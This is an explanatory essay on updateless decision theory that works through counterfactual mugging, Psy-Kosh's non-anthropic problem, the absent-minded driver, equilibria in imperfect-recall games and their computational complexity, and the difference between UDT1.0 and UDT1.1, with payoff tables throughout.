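The optimal policy depends on the probability of heads, h. A payment by the heads-self costs 100h dollars on average and brings in 10,000(1 − h) dollars, so it is not worth making if h is above 100/101, or about 99 percent. If h is 99.5 percent, the best policy is for the heads-self to refuse and the tails-self to pay, which is worth $9,949.50, compared with $9,900 if both pay. A tails-self that follows this policy loses $100 and gets nothing back in its own branch. V weights the selves by how probable their branches are, so it can be highest for a policy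 that treats them very unequally.

Leong came to think that the original version explained the problem less well than he had hoped, because it was simply a symmetrical counterfactual mugging. In the refined version, Omega tosses a coin, predicts whether the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything to the agent, including how the coin landed, and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope and inflicts $1 million worth of damage if it predicted a refusal.

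| Policy | V_heads | V_tails | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both selves pay** | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| **Only the heads-self pays** | −$1,000,001 | $0 | −$500,000.50 |
| **Only the tails-self pays** | $0 | −$1,000,001 | −$500,000.50 |
| **Both selves refuse** | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Refusing still dominates for an updated self, but now it saves only a dollar. With the larger stakes, Omega's predictions also need to be only barely better than chance for always paying to beat always refusing. The required accuracy falls from just above 50.5 percent in the original version to just above 50.00005 percent in the refined one.

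One reader rejected the conclusion, arguing that his other self does not exist. Nobody can punish a hypothetical person, he said, and he himself was hypothetical only from that person's point of view, so he would refuse and come to no harm. But the prediction in the envelope is a fact about the real branch, whichever branch that is. He is right that his own refusal doesn't trigger the damage he suffers, which depends on what he would have done on the other face. The same reasoning, though, would have led him to refuse there too. Omega would have correctly predicted that refusal, and the damage would follow.

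Another reader objected that paying people who make threats encourages more threats, so an agent might sensibly resist the $1 million version while accepting the $10,000 one, where paying encourages more offers of rewards. Leong accepted the distinction and added conditions so that the table includes every consequence of paying: nobody will ever learn what the agent did, refusing cannot discourage Omega, and Omega will never do anything similar again.

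### A self that loses without having a choice

The problems so far rely on a predictor or a simulation to link the branches. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong commenter, found a problem that needs neither. Psy-Kosh derived it from a puzzle in anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence or position. The new version is called "non-anthropic" because it replaces the copied people in that puzzle with ordinary ones.

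In the version discussed in *has anyone solved psykoshs nonanthropic problem*, ten people who all want to help children in Africa sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random as the only "decider". On tails, the organiser picks nine. Each person learns whether he or she is a decider but learns nothing about the others. The deciders then say "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates to a charity, VillageReach, according to these rules:

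| What the deciders say | Donation on heads (one decider) | Donation on tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| **All say "yea"** | $100 | $1,000 |
| **All say "nay"** | $700 | $700 |
| **They disagree** | (impossible) | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan before the toss, they would choose "nay", which brings in $700 for certain. "Yea" brings in $1,000 or $100 with equal probability, an average of $550.

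Now suppose one of them learns that she is a decider. The selection could have gone in twenty equally likely ways. Ten are heads cases, each with a different person as the only decider, and ten are tails cases, each with a different person left out. She is a decider in one heads case and nine tails cases, so she should now give tails a probability of 9/10. If everyone follows the policy of saying "yea", she expects a donation of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is more than $700.

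If she learns instead that she is not a decider, the probabilities are reversed. "Yea" is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190 to her. She had an even chance of being a decider, so her two branch objectives each have a weight of 1/2 in V:

| Policy that everyone follows | V_decider | V_non-decider | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Say "yea"** | $910 | $190 | $550 |
| **Say "nay"** | $700 | $700 | $700 |

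Changing the policy from "nay" to "yea" gains the decider $210 and costs the non-decider $510. The non-decider would strongly object, but she has no say in the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the self that would receive the $10,000 likewise has no say in whether the other self pays.

The woman's two possible selves disagree about "yea" only because the one who learns that she is a decider gives tails a probability of 9/10, while the one who learns that she is not gives it 1/10. Both selves want the same thing. All ten people want the same dollars to reach the same charity, and nobody keeps any money. In counterfactual mugging, the tails-self keeps $100 for itself by refusing, so it would be easy to blame the refusal on selfishness.

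Her evidence is sound, because if all ten people guessed how the coin landed from their own status, nine would be right whichever way it landed. But a commenter points out that on heads, the one person who guesses wrong is also the one who makes the decision. Everyone asked for an answer therefore thinks tails is 90 percent likely, although half the tosses land heads.

Another commenter changes the rules so that an outsider decides for everyone after opening one door at random and seeing whether the person behind it holds a rock, which marks a decider. The outsider should say "yea" on seeing a rock and "nay" otherwise. Each happens half the time, and the policy is worth $910 with a rock and $700 without one. The average is $805, which beats any plan the ten could have made. The probabilities and donations are the same as before, but now the person who updates can act on either observation.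 In the original problem, someone who learns she is not a decider cannot change the answer to "nay".

Several commenters attack the $910 figure because it assumes that all the deciders answer alike, which one decider acting alone cannot ensure. If the others are going to say "nay" and she says "yea", the donation is $100 on heads and nothing on tails, because her answer then differs from those of the other eight deciders. Saying "yea" is therefore worth $10 on average, compared with $700 for saying "nay". If the others are going to say "yea", saying "yea" is worth $910 on average and saying "nay" is worth $70. Both unanimous policies are therefore equilibria, and an updated decider who expects the others to keep to the plan of saying "nay" will keep to it too.

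This agrees with the earlier result that updating is harmless in separable problems. If the other nine people's answers are held fixed, a person's own answer matters only when she is a decider. The problem stops being separable when she compares policies that everyone follows, because others then act on the same policy when she is not a decider. The conflict is about which policy the group should have. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an updated self wants to refuse even if it expects the other self to pay.

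In Psy-Kosh's problem, a decider's belief that the others will answer as she does therefore worsens the outcome. If she is sure of it, she compares $910 with $700 and says "yea", as do all the other deciders. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a similar belief could lead both selves to pay.

Some commenters propose that a decider should count only her share of the responsibility, which is one ninth if there are nine deciders and all of it if there is one. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so she says "nay". The method works because being a decider is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, and dividing by the number of deciders gives both branches equal weight again. The two figures are therefore in the same ratio as 550 and 700. But she is no longer counting what the charity receives, which is the full $1,000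 however many people were responsible for it.

The conflict arises only for some biases of the coin. If tails has a prior probability of t, saying "yea" has an expected value of 100 + 900t dollars before the selection, so it beats "nay" only if t is above 2/3. A decider favours "yea" once her updated probability of tails is above 2/3, meaning t is above 2/11. Between those values of t, which include the fair coin, she wants the group to follow a policy she would have voted against beforehand.

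Stronger evidence doesn't bring the two judgements together. Suppose there are N people, all of whom are deciders on tails and only one of whom is a decider on heads. A decider's probability of tails is then N/(N + 1), which is 10/11 for ten people and over 99.9999 percent for a million. As N grows, her valuation of "yea" approaches $1,000, but V remains $550 because somebody still has to answer on heads. In the limit, a decider is certain of tails, and saying "yea" gains $300 on tails but loses $600 on heads, which she has ruled out. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, with "yea" corresponding to a refusal to pay Omega. The main difference is that in Psy-Kosh's problem another person answers on heads, whereas in counterfactual mugging Omega relies on a prediction.

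### Which selves gain from the better policy

*Two Types of Updatelessness* classifies problems by who benefits when an agent stops updating. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in the situation where it makes the decision. The example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent could work out the predictor's forecast but does better by not acting on it. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves, which the deciding self "does not even believe in any more".

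The games above can be sorted in the same way by taking two policies and asking how much each self gains from the one that V favours:

| Problem | Policy V favours, and the alternative | Gain or loss to each self | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$10 or $20** | Both choose $20, not $10 | Heads +$10, tails +$10 | +$10 |
| **Invented example** | Both choose a, not b | Heads +$20, tails −$10 | +$5 |
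| **Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma** | Both pay, not refuse | Heads +$9,900, tails +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| **Psy-Kosh's problem** | All say "nay", not "yea" | Decider −$210, non-decider +$510 | +$150 |

The problem with $10 and $20 and the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma are both all-upside, although updated selves have no conflict in the first and a severe conflict in the second. The all-upside test compares whole policies, while an updated self that takes the other's choice as given compares only its own two actions. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, both selves benefit if both switch from refusing to paying, but paying costs each self $100 and benefits only the other.

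An all-upside change raises the payoff after every observation, so it is an improvement under any prior. A mixed-upside change helps some selves at the expense of others, so whether it is an improvement depends on the prior probabilities of their branches. *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests that an agent might therefore use separate methods, with a strong guarantee for all-upside cases and a weaker one for mixed-upside cases.

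A commenter there doubts that the division is drawn correctly, because in both kinds of cases the gains go to different possible selves. In counterfactual mugging, the deciding self exists whatever it does, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, a different choice can mean that the agent was never in that situation.

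## What a shared objective guarantees and what it does not

If every self maximises V, the selves all rank policies in the same order. They still have to arrive at the same policy, however, and each self controls only one entry of it.

### Why no self gains by leaving an optimal policy

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest V. When all the selves maximise V, every optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, let p be an optimal policy, and suppose that the self at observation x could gain by switching to another action while all the other selves kept to p. The switch would produce a policy q that differs from p only at x. Since the self's payoff is V, V(q) would be greater than V(p), which is impossible because p is optimal.

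An agent with finitely many observations and actions has finitely many policies, so at least one of them is optimal and the game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. Groups of selves can't gain by switching together either, because that would produce a policy with a higher V than the optimal policy p. The result doesn't require the problem to be separable, so it also holds when predictors link the branches.

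Updated selves do not have V as their payoff, so the proof fails for them, and they abandon the optimal policy in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

### Following the optimal policy alone

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a 2018 post by cousin_it, draws a practical conclusion from this result. Most formulations of updateless decision theory are self-referential, because the agent works out what would follow if its algorithm gave a certain output everywhere it runs. An agent using such a theory among other people would have to prove detailed theorems about their minds, and for years cousin_it had told people that this made the theory useless in real life.

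The post proposes a simpler rule for games in which all players have the same utility function. Each player finds the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility, and keeps to it no matter how its beliefs change during the game. The other players only have to be rational enough. They don't have to run the same algorithm, and they have no incentive to cheat. So cousin_it argued that a player can follow the rule unilaterally in cases such as Psy-Kosh's problem. The rule does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently, and cousin_it took this as a sign that the rule has the right scope.

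A commenter objected that the rule still relies on the other players. In Psy-Kosh's problem, one person should not say "nay" if everybody else says "yea". This also holds under V, given the earlier figures. Saying "nay" alone lowers a decider's expected donation from $910 to $70. She had an even chance of being a decider, so V falls by half that difference, from $550 to $130.

The theorem guarantees only that keeping to an optimal policy is best if the others keep to it too. The commenter suggested that a player is "justified in assuming" that they will, but the player still has to assume it. cousin_it accepted the wording but admitted being very unsure about the idea.

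The word "simplest" in the rule breaks ties. Keeping left and keeping right are both optimal for the two cars on the narrow road, so the drivers need a reason beyond their shared objective to expect the same arrangement.

### Equilibria that fall short of the optimum

The converse of the theorem is false. In an equilibrium, no single self can raise V by changing its own action, but several selves might raise it by changing theirs together. The earlier common-interest game pays 2 if both selves choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ, so both choosing B is such an equilibrium.

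If the other self chooses A with probability q, then A is worth 2q and B is worth 1 − q. B is therefore better only when q is below 1/3, so a self needs to be more than 2/3 sure that the other will choose B. If the prize for both choosing A were 100 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 100/101 sure. The more the selves lose by staying at the poor equilibrium, the more certain each must be that the other will choose B for B to be the better choice.

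This game has a third equilibrium, in which each self chooses A with probability 1/3. V is then 2/3, lower than in the other two. Neither self can change V by changing its own probability alone, but V would rise if both moved their probabilities slightly in the same direction. An equilibrium can therefore be worse than other policies close to it.

The selves could try to raise V by taking turns, each choosing its best action given what the other currently does. Every change would raise V, so they would never return to an earlier pair of actions and would eventually stop at an equilibrium. But if both started by choosing B, neither would ever switch.

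Perfect memory does not always remove the problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a version in which the player chooses left or right, remembers her choice, and then chooses again. Choosing right twice yields 2, choosing left twice yields 1, and a mixture yields nothing. One policy is to choose left first, and then left again whatever the first choice was. The first self won't switch to right, because the policy prescribes left afterwards and she would get nothing. The self that would act after an initial right could make that switch worthwhile by also choosing right. But her situation never arises under the policy, so her action has no effect on V and she has no reason to prefer right to left.

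An updated self does better here. Once she has seen that she chose right the first time, she prefers 2 to 0 and chooses right again. The first self can foresee this, so she starts with right. V gives no weight to an observation that the policy makes impossible, so selves that each maximise V can be stuck because of a bad action that none of them ever takes.

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, find that giving a lone player perfect memory can lower her payoff under some definitions of equilibrium. They regard this as a pathology, since she can always ignore what she remembers, and they propose stricter definitions that avoid it.

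### The absent-minded driver

So far, each self has had its own observation. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) examines what happens when the same observation can occur twice. It uses the example of the absent-minded driver, who gets a payoff of 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both.

The note *Paradox of the absentminded driver* reproduces their statement of the puzzle, which begins with a driver who does not randomise. Always continuing pays 1 and always exiting pays 0, so she plans to continue. When she reaches an intersection, she reasons that she is equally likely to be at either of the two. Exiting pays 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, so she now wants to exit. But if she exits at any intersection she reaches, she must be at the first one, where exiting pays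 0, so she wants to continue after all.

Randomising removes the circularity. If the driver continues with probability c at each intersection, her expected payoff is V(c) = 4c − 3c². Arbital's *Absentminded driver* sets the derivative, 4 − 6c, to zero and finds that her best plan is c = 2/3, with an expected payoff of 4/3.

Suppose she adopts this plan and reaches an intersection. As before, she assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection and 2/5 to being at the second. This time she considers changing her action only at this intersection, and assumes she follows the plan at the other.

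| Action now | If this is the first (3/5) | If this is the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| **Continue** | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The 2 is her expected payoff if she continues at the first intersection, since she then has a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1. Both actions have an expected payoff of 8/5, so she has no reason to abandon the plan.

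Her average payoff is 8/5 when averaged over visits to intersections, where drives that reach both count double, and 4/3 when averaged over drives. The higher figure doesn't mean that reaching an intersection has made her richer.

Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the two stages differ but produce no inconsistency. Gilboa rewrote the problem because, as he argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, decision problems can and should be formulated so that no information set contains two points on the same path.

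A coin could decide which of two agents stands at the first intersection and which at the second. If both agents must continue with the same probability, the best probability is still 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. But if they can take different roles, one can always continue and the other always exit. Half the time the exiting agent comes first and they get 0, and half the time it comes second and they get 4, so the expected payoff is 2. The original driver can't do this, because both intersections give her the same observation and her policy must therefore continue with the same probability at each.

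### Taylor's theorem

The equality at the intersection is an instance of a general result that the researcher Jessica Taylor proved for what she called memoryless Cartesian environments. *CDT=EDT=UDT* builds on her work. In these environments, the agent passes through a series of states, making an observation and taking an action in each, and remembers nothing from earlier states. A policy gives a probability for each action after each observation.

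Taylor's agent reasons as the driver did at the intersection. It gives each state that produces the observation a probability proportional to how often it expects to be there. In this setting, this rule matches the *self-indication assumption*, a principle in anthropic reasoning that favours possibilities containing more observers in one's position. The agent then reasons causally, treating its choice as affecting only the present occasion and assuming that it follows the policy on all others. A policy is *locally optimal* if, after every observation, each action it might take is at least as good as any alternative by this calculation. Taylor proves that every optimal policy is locally optimal, but that some locally optimal policies are not optimal.

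To see why the first part holds, take a policy that chooses action a with some probability after observation x, and move a small amount of that probability, ε, to action b. On any run through the environment, this can change what the agent does on each visit to x. The chance that it changes two visits on the same run is of the order of ε², which becomes negligible as ε shrinks. What remains is the effect of changing one visit at a time, so that

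change in V ≈ ε × (expected visits to x) × (causal value of b − causal value of a).

If b had the higher causal value, a small enough shift toward b would raise V, so the policy would not be optimal. In the driver's case, the average number of visits is 5/3 and both actions have a causal value of 8/5. The difference between them is 0, which matches the zero derivative of V at c = 2/3.

The proof relies on small shifts in probability, so the agent must be able to randomise. The driver who couldn't randomise wanted to abandon her best plan because switching from always continuing to always exiting is a large shift, and for large shifts the effect of changing her action on both visits is no longer negligible. The agent must also know exactly which states are compatible with what it sees. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption that information sets divide the decision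 points into separate groups, and constructs a case in which the best plan is not the best action when the time comes to act.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits Piccione and Rubinstein with the result for problems in which exact copies are the only link between the agent and its surroundings, and extends it to other kinds of predictor. In Newcomb's problem, one of its examples, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If the prediction is right three times in four, taking only the opaque box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000.

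Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the simulated choice, and on heads it fills the box at random. The agent therefore makes 1.5 choices on average, one third of them in simulation. Taking only the opaque box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is in the simulation and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so a causal reasoner values it at about $332,667 more than taking both. Multiplying by the 1.5 expected choices gives $499,000, which is the difference in expected payoff between the two policies.

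Their general result covers any predictor or other agent whose behaviour depends smoothly on the probabilities in the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump, a tiny change in the policy can have a large effect. They show that in some such cases, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities makes causal reasoning compatible with the optimal policy.

### A driver who always exits

The second part of Taylor's theorem says that local optimality is not enough. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai illustrated this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. Her expected payoff is now

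V(c) = (1 − c) + 2c².

The best policy is to continue every time, which pays 2. But suppose her policy is always to exit. She then knows she is at the first intersection, because she would never reach the second. If she continued just this once, she would exit at the next intersection and get 0, so she exits now and gets 1. Always exiting is therefore locally optimal, although it pays only half of what she could get, and Dai thought the reasoning behind it obviously crazy.

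If she continues with probability 1/4, she visits the second intersection an average of 1/4 times per drive, so she gives probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 to being at the first and the second. Exiting and continuing are then each worth 4/5, so this policy is also locally optimal, even though its expected payoff of 7/8 is the lowest of any policy available to her.

Updating causes neither result, since reaching an intersection rules out no branch. The driver at the first intersection and the driver at the second have the same utility function, observation and objective. She gets stuck because she assumes that her action at one intersection leaves her action at the other unchanged. If she changed both together, she would compare V(0) = 1 with V(1) = 2 and continue.

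An evidential reasoner does treat them together, because choosing to continue here is evidence that she also continues at the other intersection. Caspar Oesterheld explained to Dai how this works with another anthropic principle, the *self-sampling assumption*. For each value of c, the driver works out the probability of each possible drive and divides it equally among the intersections on that drive. When she averages her payoffs over all these positions, the shares for each drive add up to its original probability, so the average is V(c) and she chooses the c that is best in advance.

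Demski's post originally treated causal reasoning with self-indication, evidential reasoning with self-sampling, and the first version of updateless decision theory as equivalent. Dai replied that they differ in how much they can coordinate, and Demski amended the post. Causal reasoning with self-indication can't coordinate choices even when they follow the same observation. Evidential reasoning with self-sampling can coordinate those choices, but not choices that follow different observations. Dai thinks the first version of updateless decision theory can probably coordinate some choices that follow different observations, but that others require the agent to choose a whole policy.

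Some problems do not have this trap. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a negotiation in which the person receiving offers faces a version of the driver's problem. Judging at the moment of decision gives exactly the same equilibria as judging in advance.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for each of the two ways of reasoning, for a player who forgets. In a *CDT equilibrium*, named after causal decision theory, she can't gain by changing her action on a single occasion. In an *EDT equilibrium*, named after evidential decision theory, she can't gain by changing her action every time she makes a given observation, while her actions at other observations stay fixed.

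An EDT equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium of a common-interest game with one player for each observation, so it is an equilibrium between selves as described here. Every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse.

One of their examples separates all three. The player can face two different observations. At the first, she chooses L, C or R. If she chooses L, she faces that observation again and doesn't remember the earlier time. At the second, she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R first and then Y. She gets nothing for any other sequence.

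| Policy | V | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C, then X** | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| **Always R, then Y** | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **L or R with equal probability, then X** | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A player who always chooses C can't gain by changing one choice, because she needs both an L and an R to earn the 5. But she can gain by mixing L and R on every visit, so this first policy is not an EDT equilibrium. Under the second policy, she chooses R at the first observation and Y at the second, and she can't gain by changing her behaviour at only one of them. To reach the 5/4, she must change both at once.

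If no observation can occur twice in one run, as with the two selves in the coin case, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same. Poor equilibria are still possible because different selves can fail to coordinate.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

An agent could avoid poor equilibria by calculating the optimal policy, but this may take too long. With thirty observations and two actions at each, there are more than a billion policies that don't randomise. A lone player who remembers everything can still find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

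This fails when she forgets. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is then *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. It remains NP-hard even if no observation occurs twice, no run lasts more than four steps and the player never has more than two actions. The same difficulty arises with many predictors. If a predictor simulates the agent, the agent acts once in the simulation and once in reality, and the second time it doesn't know what it did the first time.

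Equilibria are easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of V, so an agent can look for one by repeatedly adjusting its probabilities in the direction that raises V. The table combines their results with those of *Imperfect-Recall Games* for a single forgetful player. High precision means the permitted error can be exponentially small compared with the size of the problem.

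| Task | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide whether a policy reaches a target payoff** | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| **Find an EDT equilibrium (fixed number of actions per observation)** | Polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| **Find a CDT equilibrium** | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. PLS and CLS are classes of problems solved by step-by-step improvement, over discrete options in PLS and continuous quantities in CLS. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in both classes can't be solved in polynomial time but are easier than NP-hard problems, and that CLS is smaller than PLS.

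An agent can find an equilibrium without knowing how good that equilibrium is. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium of either kind that reaches a given payoff. So selves that have settled on one policy have no known quick method that works for every game to check whether a better one exists.

Later work has looked for easier cases. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a new class of imperfect-recall games that can be solved in polynomial time. It also shows that any imperfect-recall game in which no observation occurs twice in a run can be transformed into one where the player forgets only her own past actions. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken, which rules out the absent-minded driver.

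Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how serious the difficulty is in practice. They generated 61 problems of three types: agents tested in simulation before deployment, agents that must forget private information, and random decision trees. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes was able to finish on only 28 percent of the problems, all of them small. The other methods looked only for CDT equilibria and handled much larger problems, some with millions of decision points.

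In the cases reported in detail, these methods reached the optimum whenever the commercial program had established it. On harder problems, they often stopped at different values. Methods based on regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, matched the best value found by any method on 70 to 74 percent of the problems, compared with 44 percent for ordinary gradient descent. On one specially constructed problem, all of these gradient descent and regret matching methods settle on an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

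## Choosing one action or choosing the whole policy

Selves that share the objective V can still settle on a poor policy, because each controls only one action and must predict what the others will do. Updateless decision theory has two versions that handle this problem differently. Under UDT1.0, Wei Dai's original 2009 theory, the agent picks the best action for the observation it has made. Under UDT1.1, his 2010 amendment, the agent picks the best whole policy and then takes the action that policy assigns to the observation.

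### The two rules

McAllister writes both versions as formulas. Let E be a complete account of what happens in every branch the agent cares about, and let U(E) be the value of that account. In the coin case, E covers both heads and tails, and U(E) is the average of the two results. After observation x, UDT1.0 chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_E M(x, a, E) U(E)

Here M(x, a, E) is the probability that events follow E if the agent's algorithm returns a when given x. Dai calls the source of these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition". UDT1.1 looks for the policy p that maximises

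Σ_E M(p, E) U(E)

This sum is V(p). Once the agent has found the best policy p\*, it looks up x and does p\*(x).

Both versions are updateless, because neither formula drops the branches that x excludes. They differ in what the agent has to estimate. To estimate M(p, E), the agent only has to predict how the world responds, because a policy specifies what every self does. An action specifies what only one self does, so to estimate M(x, a, E) the agent also has to guess what all the other selves do, given that this one does a. McAllister points out that Dai never explains exactly how the mathematical intuition produces its probabilities.

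In many problems the guess makes no difference. Only one self has a choice in counterfactual mugging, so choosing an action is the same as choosing a policy. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, each payment adds $4,950 to V whatever the other self does. A UDT1.0 agent therefore pays unless it is certain that the two selves always do opposite things, in which case paying and refusing have equal value.

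### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai at first assumed that choosing the best action at each observation would produce the best policy. In 2010 he found a counterexample. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

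Suppose each copy values the other's money as much as its own. The four policies are then worth:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A on either number** | A | A | $0 |
| **B on either number** | B | B | $0 |
| **A on 1, B on 2** | A | B | $20 |
| **B on 1, A on 2** | B | A | $20 |

A copy that uses UDT1.0 and sees the number 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will do if it chooses A itself. Because the two run the same algorithm, it might conclude that they will choose alike. Choosing A then leads to two As, and choosing B leads to two Bs. Both outcomes are worth nothing, so the copy has no reason to prefer either choice.

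It might instead conclude that copy 2 will do the opposite. A and B then each earn $20, so the copy is again indifferent and may as well take A because A comes first. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing, and the belief that they would differ was false. If the copy thinks that, whatever it does itself, copy 2 is equally likely to choose either letter, the two actions tie again, at an expected $10 each.

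If each copy tossed a coin, they would differ half the time and get an average of $10 between them. That is the best they could do without the numbers, because both would observe the same thing and would have to choose A with the same probability c, which gives V = 40c(1 − c). They can get $20 by using the numbers instead.

An agent that uses UDT1.1 compares the four policies before it considers its own number. Two of them tie at $20, so it picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Both copies do the same calculation and pick the same policy. Copy 1 then looks up its number in that policy and finds A, while Copy 2 finds B.

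The copies must break the tie in the same way. If copy 1 settled on "A on 1, B on 2" and copy 2 on "B on 1, A on 2", both would choose A. Dai therefore claimed that the fix works where all the agents have the same source code and preferences. A reader asked what would happen if the agents ran different programs and Omega labelled them with a spade and a club. Bridge players rank spades above clubs, but clubs come first alphabetically, so two agents that each listed the policies in a sensible order could still pick different ones.

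People find the original problem easy. One reader imagined having the number 1 and chose A, because the first letter goes naturally with the first number and his copy would probably notice the same pairing. Dai replied that he had never doubted someone could find the answer. He wanted to know whether an agent could reach it purely by reasoning about how its own choice is connected with the choices of its other instances. In this problem it can't, even though all the instances want the same thing. Dai took that as a sign that such reasoning may never produce a fair outcome among agents that want different things.

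### Whether the right beliefs are enough

A defender of UDT1.0 answered that the formula places few restrictions on M, and that some choices of M solve the problem. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then expects $20 for choosing A and nothing for choosing B, while copy 2 expects the reverse. They choose differently and collect the money, and both beliefs turn out true.

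A critic called this cheating, because you can make an agent take any action by choosing the right mathematical intuition for it. The defender replied that he was only proving that such agents exist, and that Dai had not explained where the intuition comes from either.

He was right about the formula, but somebody still had to choose between the two good policies and give each copy a belief that fitted the choice. UDT1.1 does this explicitly. True beliefs can also lead to a worse outcome. In the earlier common-interest game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, two UDT1.0 selves that are each sure the other will choose B are both right, but they get 1, while an agent that compares whole policies gets 2.

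### Two games with buttons

Abram Demski and cousin_it disagreed in the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* about what UDT1.1 adds. Demski sees it as a way of selecting among equilibria. Every optimal policy is an equilibrium, so an agent that adopts the best policy also picks the best equilibrium, whereas a self that only does its part in some equilibrium may be in a bad one. According to cousin_it, UDT1.1 fixes a fault in how UDT1.0 handles observations, which lets the selves reach equilibria they could not reach under UDT1.0.

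cousin_it offered a pair of games to separate the two ideas. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. In the first game, both win $100 if both press button 1, both win $200 if both press button 2, and neither wins anything if they press different buttons. This game has a good and a bad equilibrium, but cousin_it thinks UDT1.0 can solve it.

In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The game has only one equilibrium, but cousin_it thinks UDT1.0 still fails.

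These verdicts assume a strict reading of the theory, in which an agent acts only on what it can prove. A UDT1.0 player looks for proofs of the form "if all my instances that see x do a, I will get this much". In the first game, Alice and Bob see the same thing, so the player can prove that pressing 2 brings $200 and pressing 1 brings $100. In the second, a player who hears "press 1" doesn't know what the other player has heard. If the other heard "press 2", the payoff isn't determined by what players who hear "press 1" do. A UDT1.1 player looks for proofs about policies, and can prove that pressing whichever button the experimenter names brings $500.

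Demski thought an agent that weighs probabilities would solve the first game only if it assumed a helpful correlation between Alice's action and Bob's, and nothing in UDT1.0 would reliably produce that assumption. Without it, Alice may press button 1 simply because she expects Bob to.

Demski could not at first see the difficulty in the second game, since obeying is better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. Alice wins at least $100 if she obeys and at most $100 if she doesn't, so obeying is better unless she is certain that Bob will do the opposite of whatever she does. For an agent that weighs probabilities, the second game is therefore easier than the first, the reverse of what cousin_it had claimed. cousin_it granted that the distinction might be less clear for such agents, and said that nobody could know until someone formalised mathematical intuition.

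Demski suggested that UDT1.1 basically amounted to a tie-breaking rule. cousin_it replied that every decision theory needs such a rule, and changed Dai's problem so that both copies prefer the same one of the two good policies. For example, "A on 1, B on 2" might pay $40 in total while the reverse still pays $20. The best policy is then unique, but an agent that relies on proofs still can't prove what copy 1 will get by choosing A, because that depends on what copy 2 chooses.

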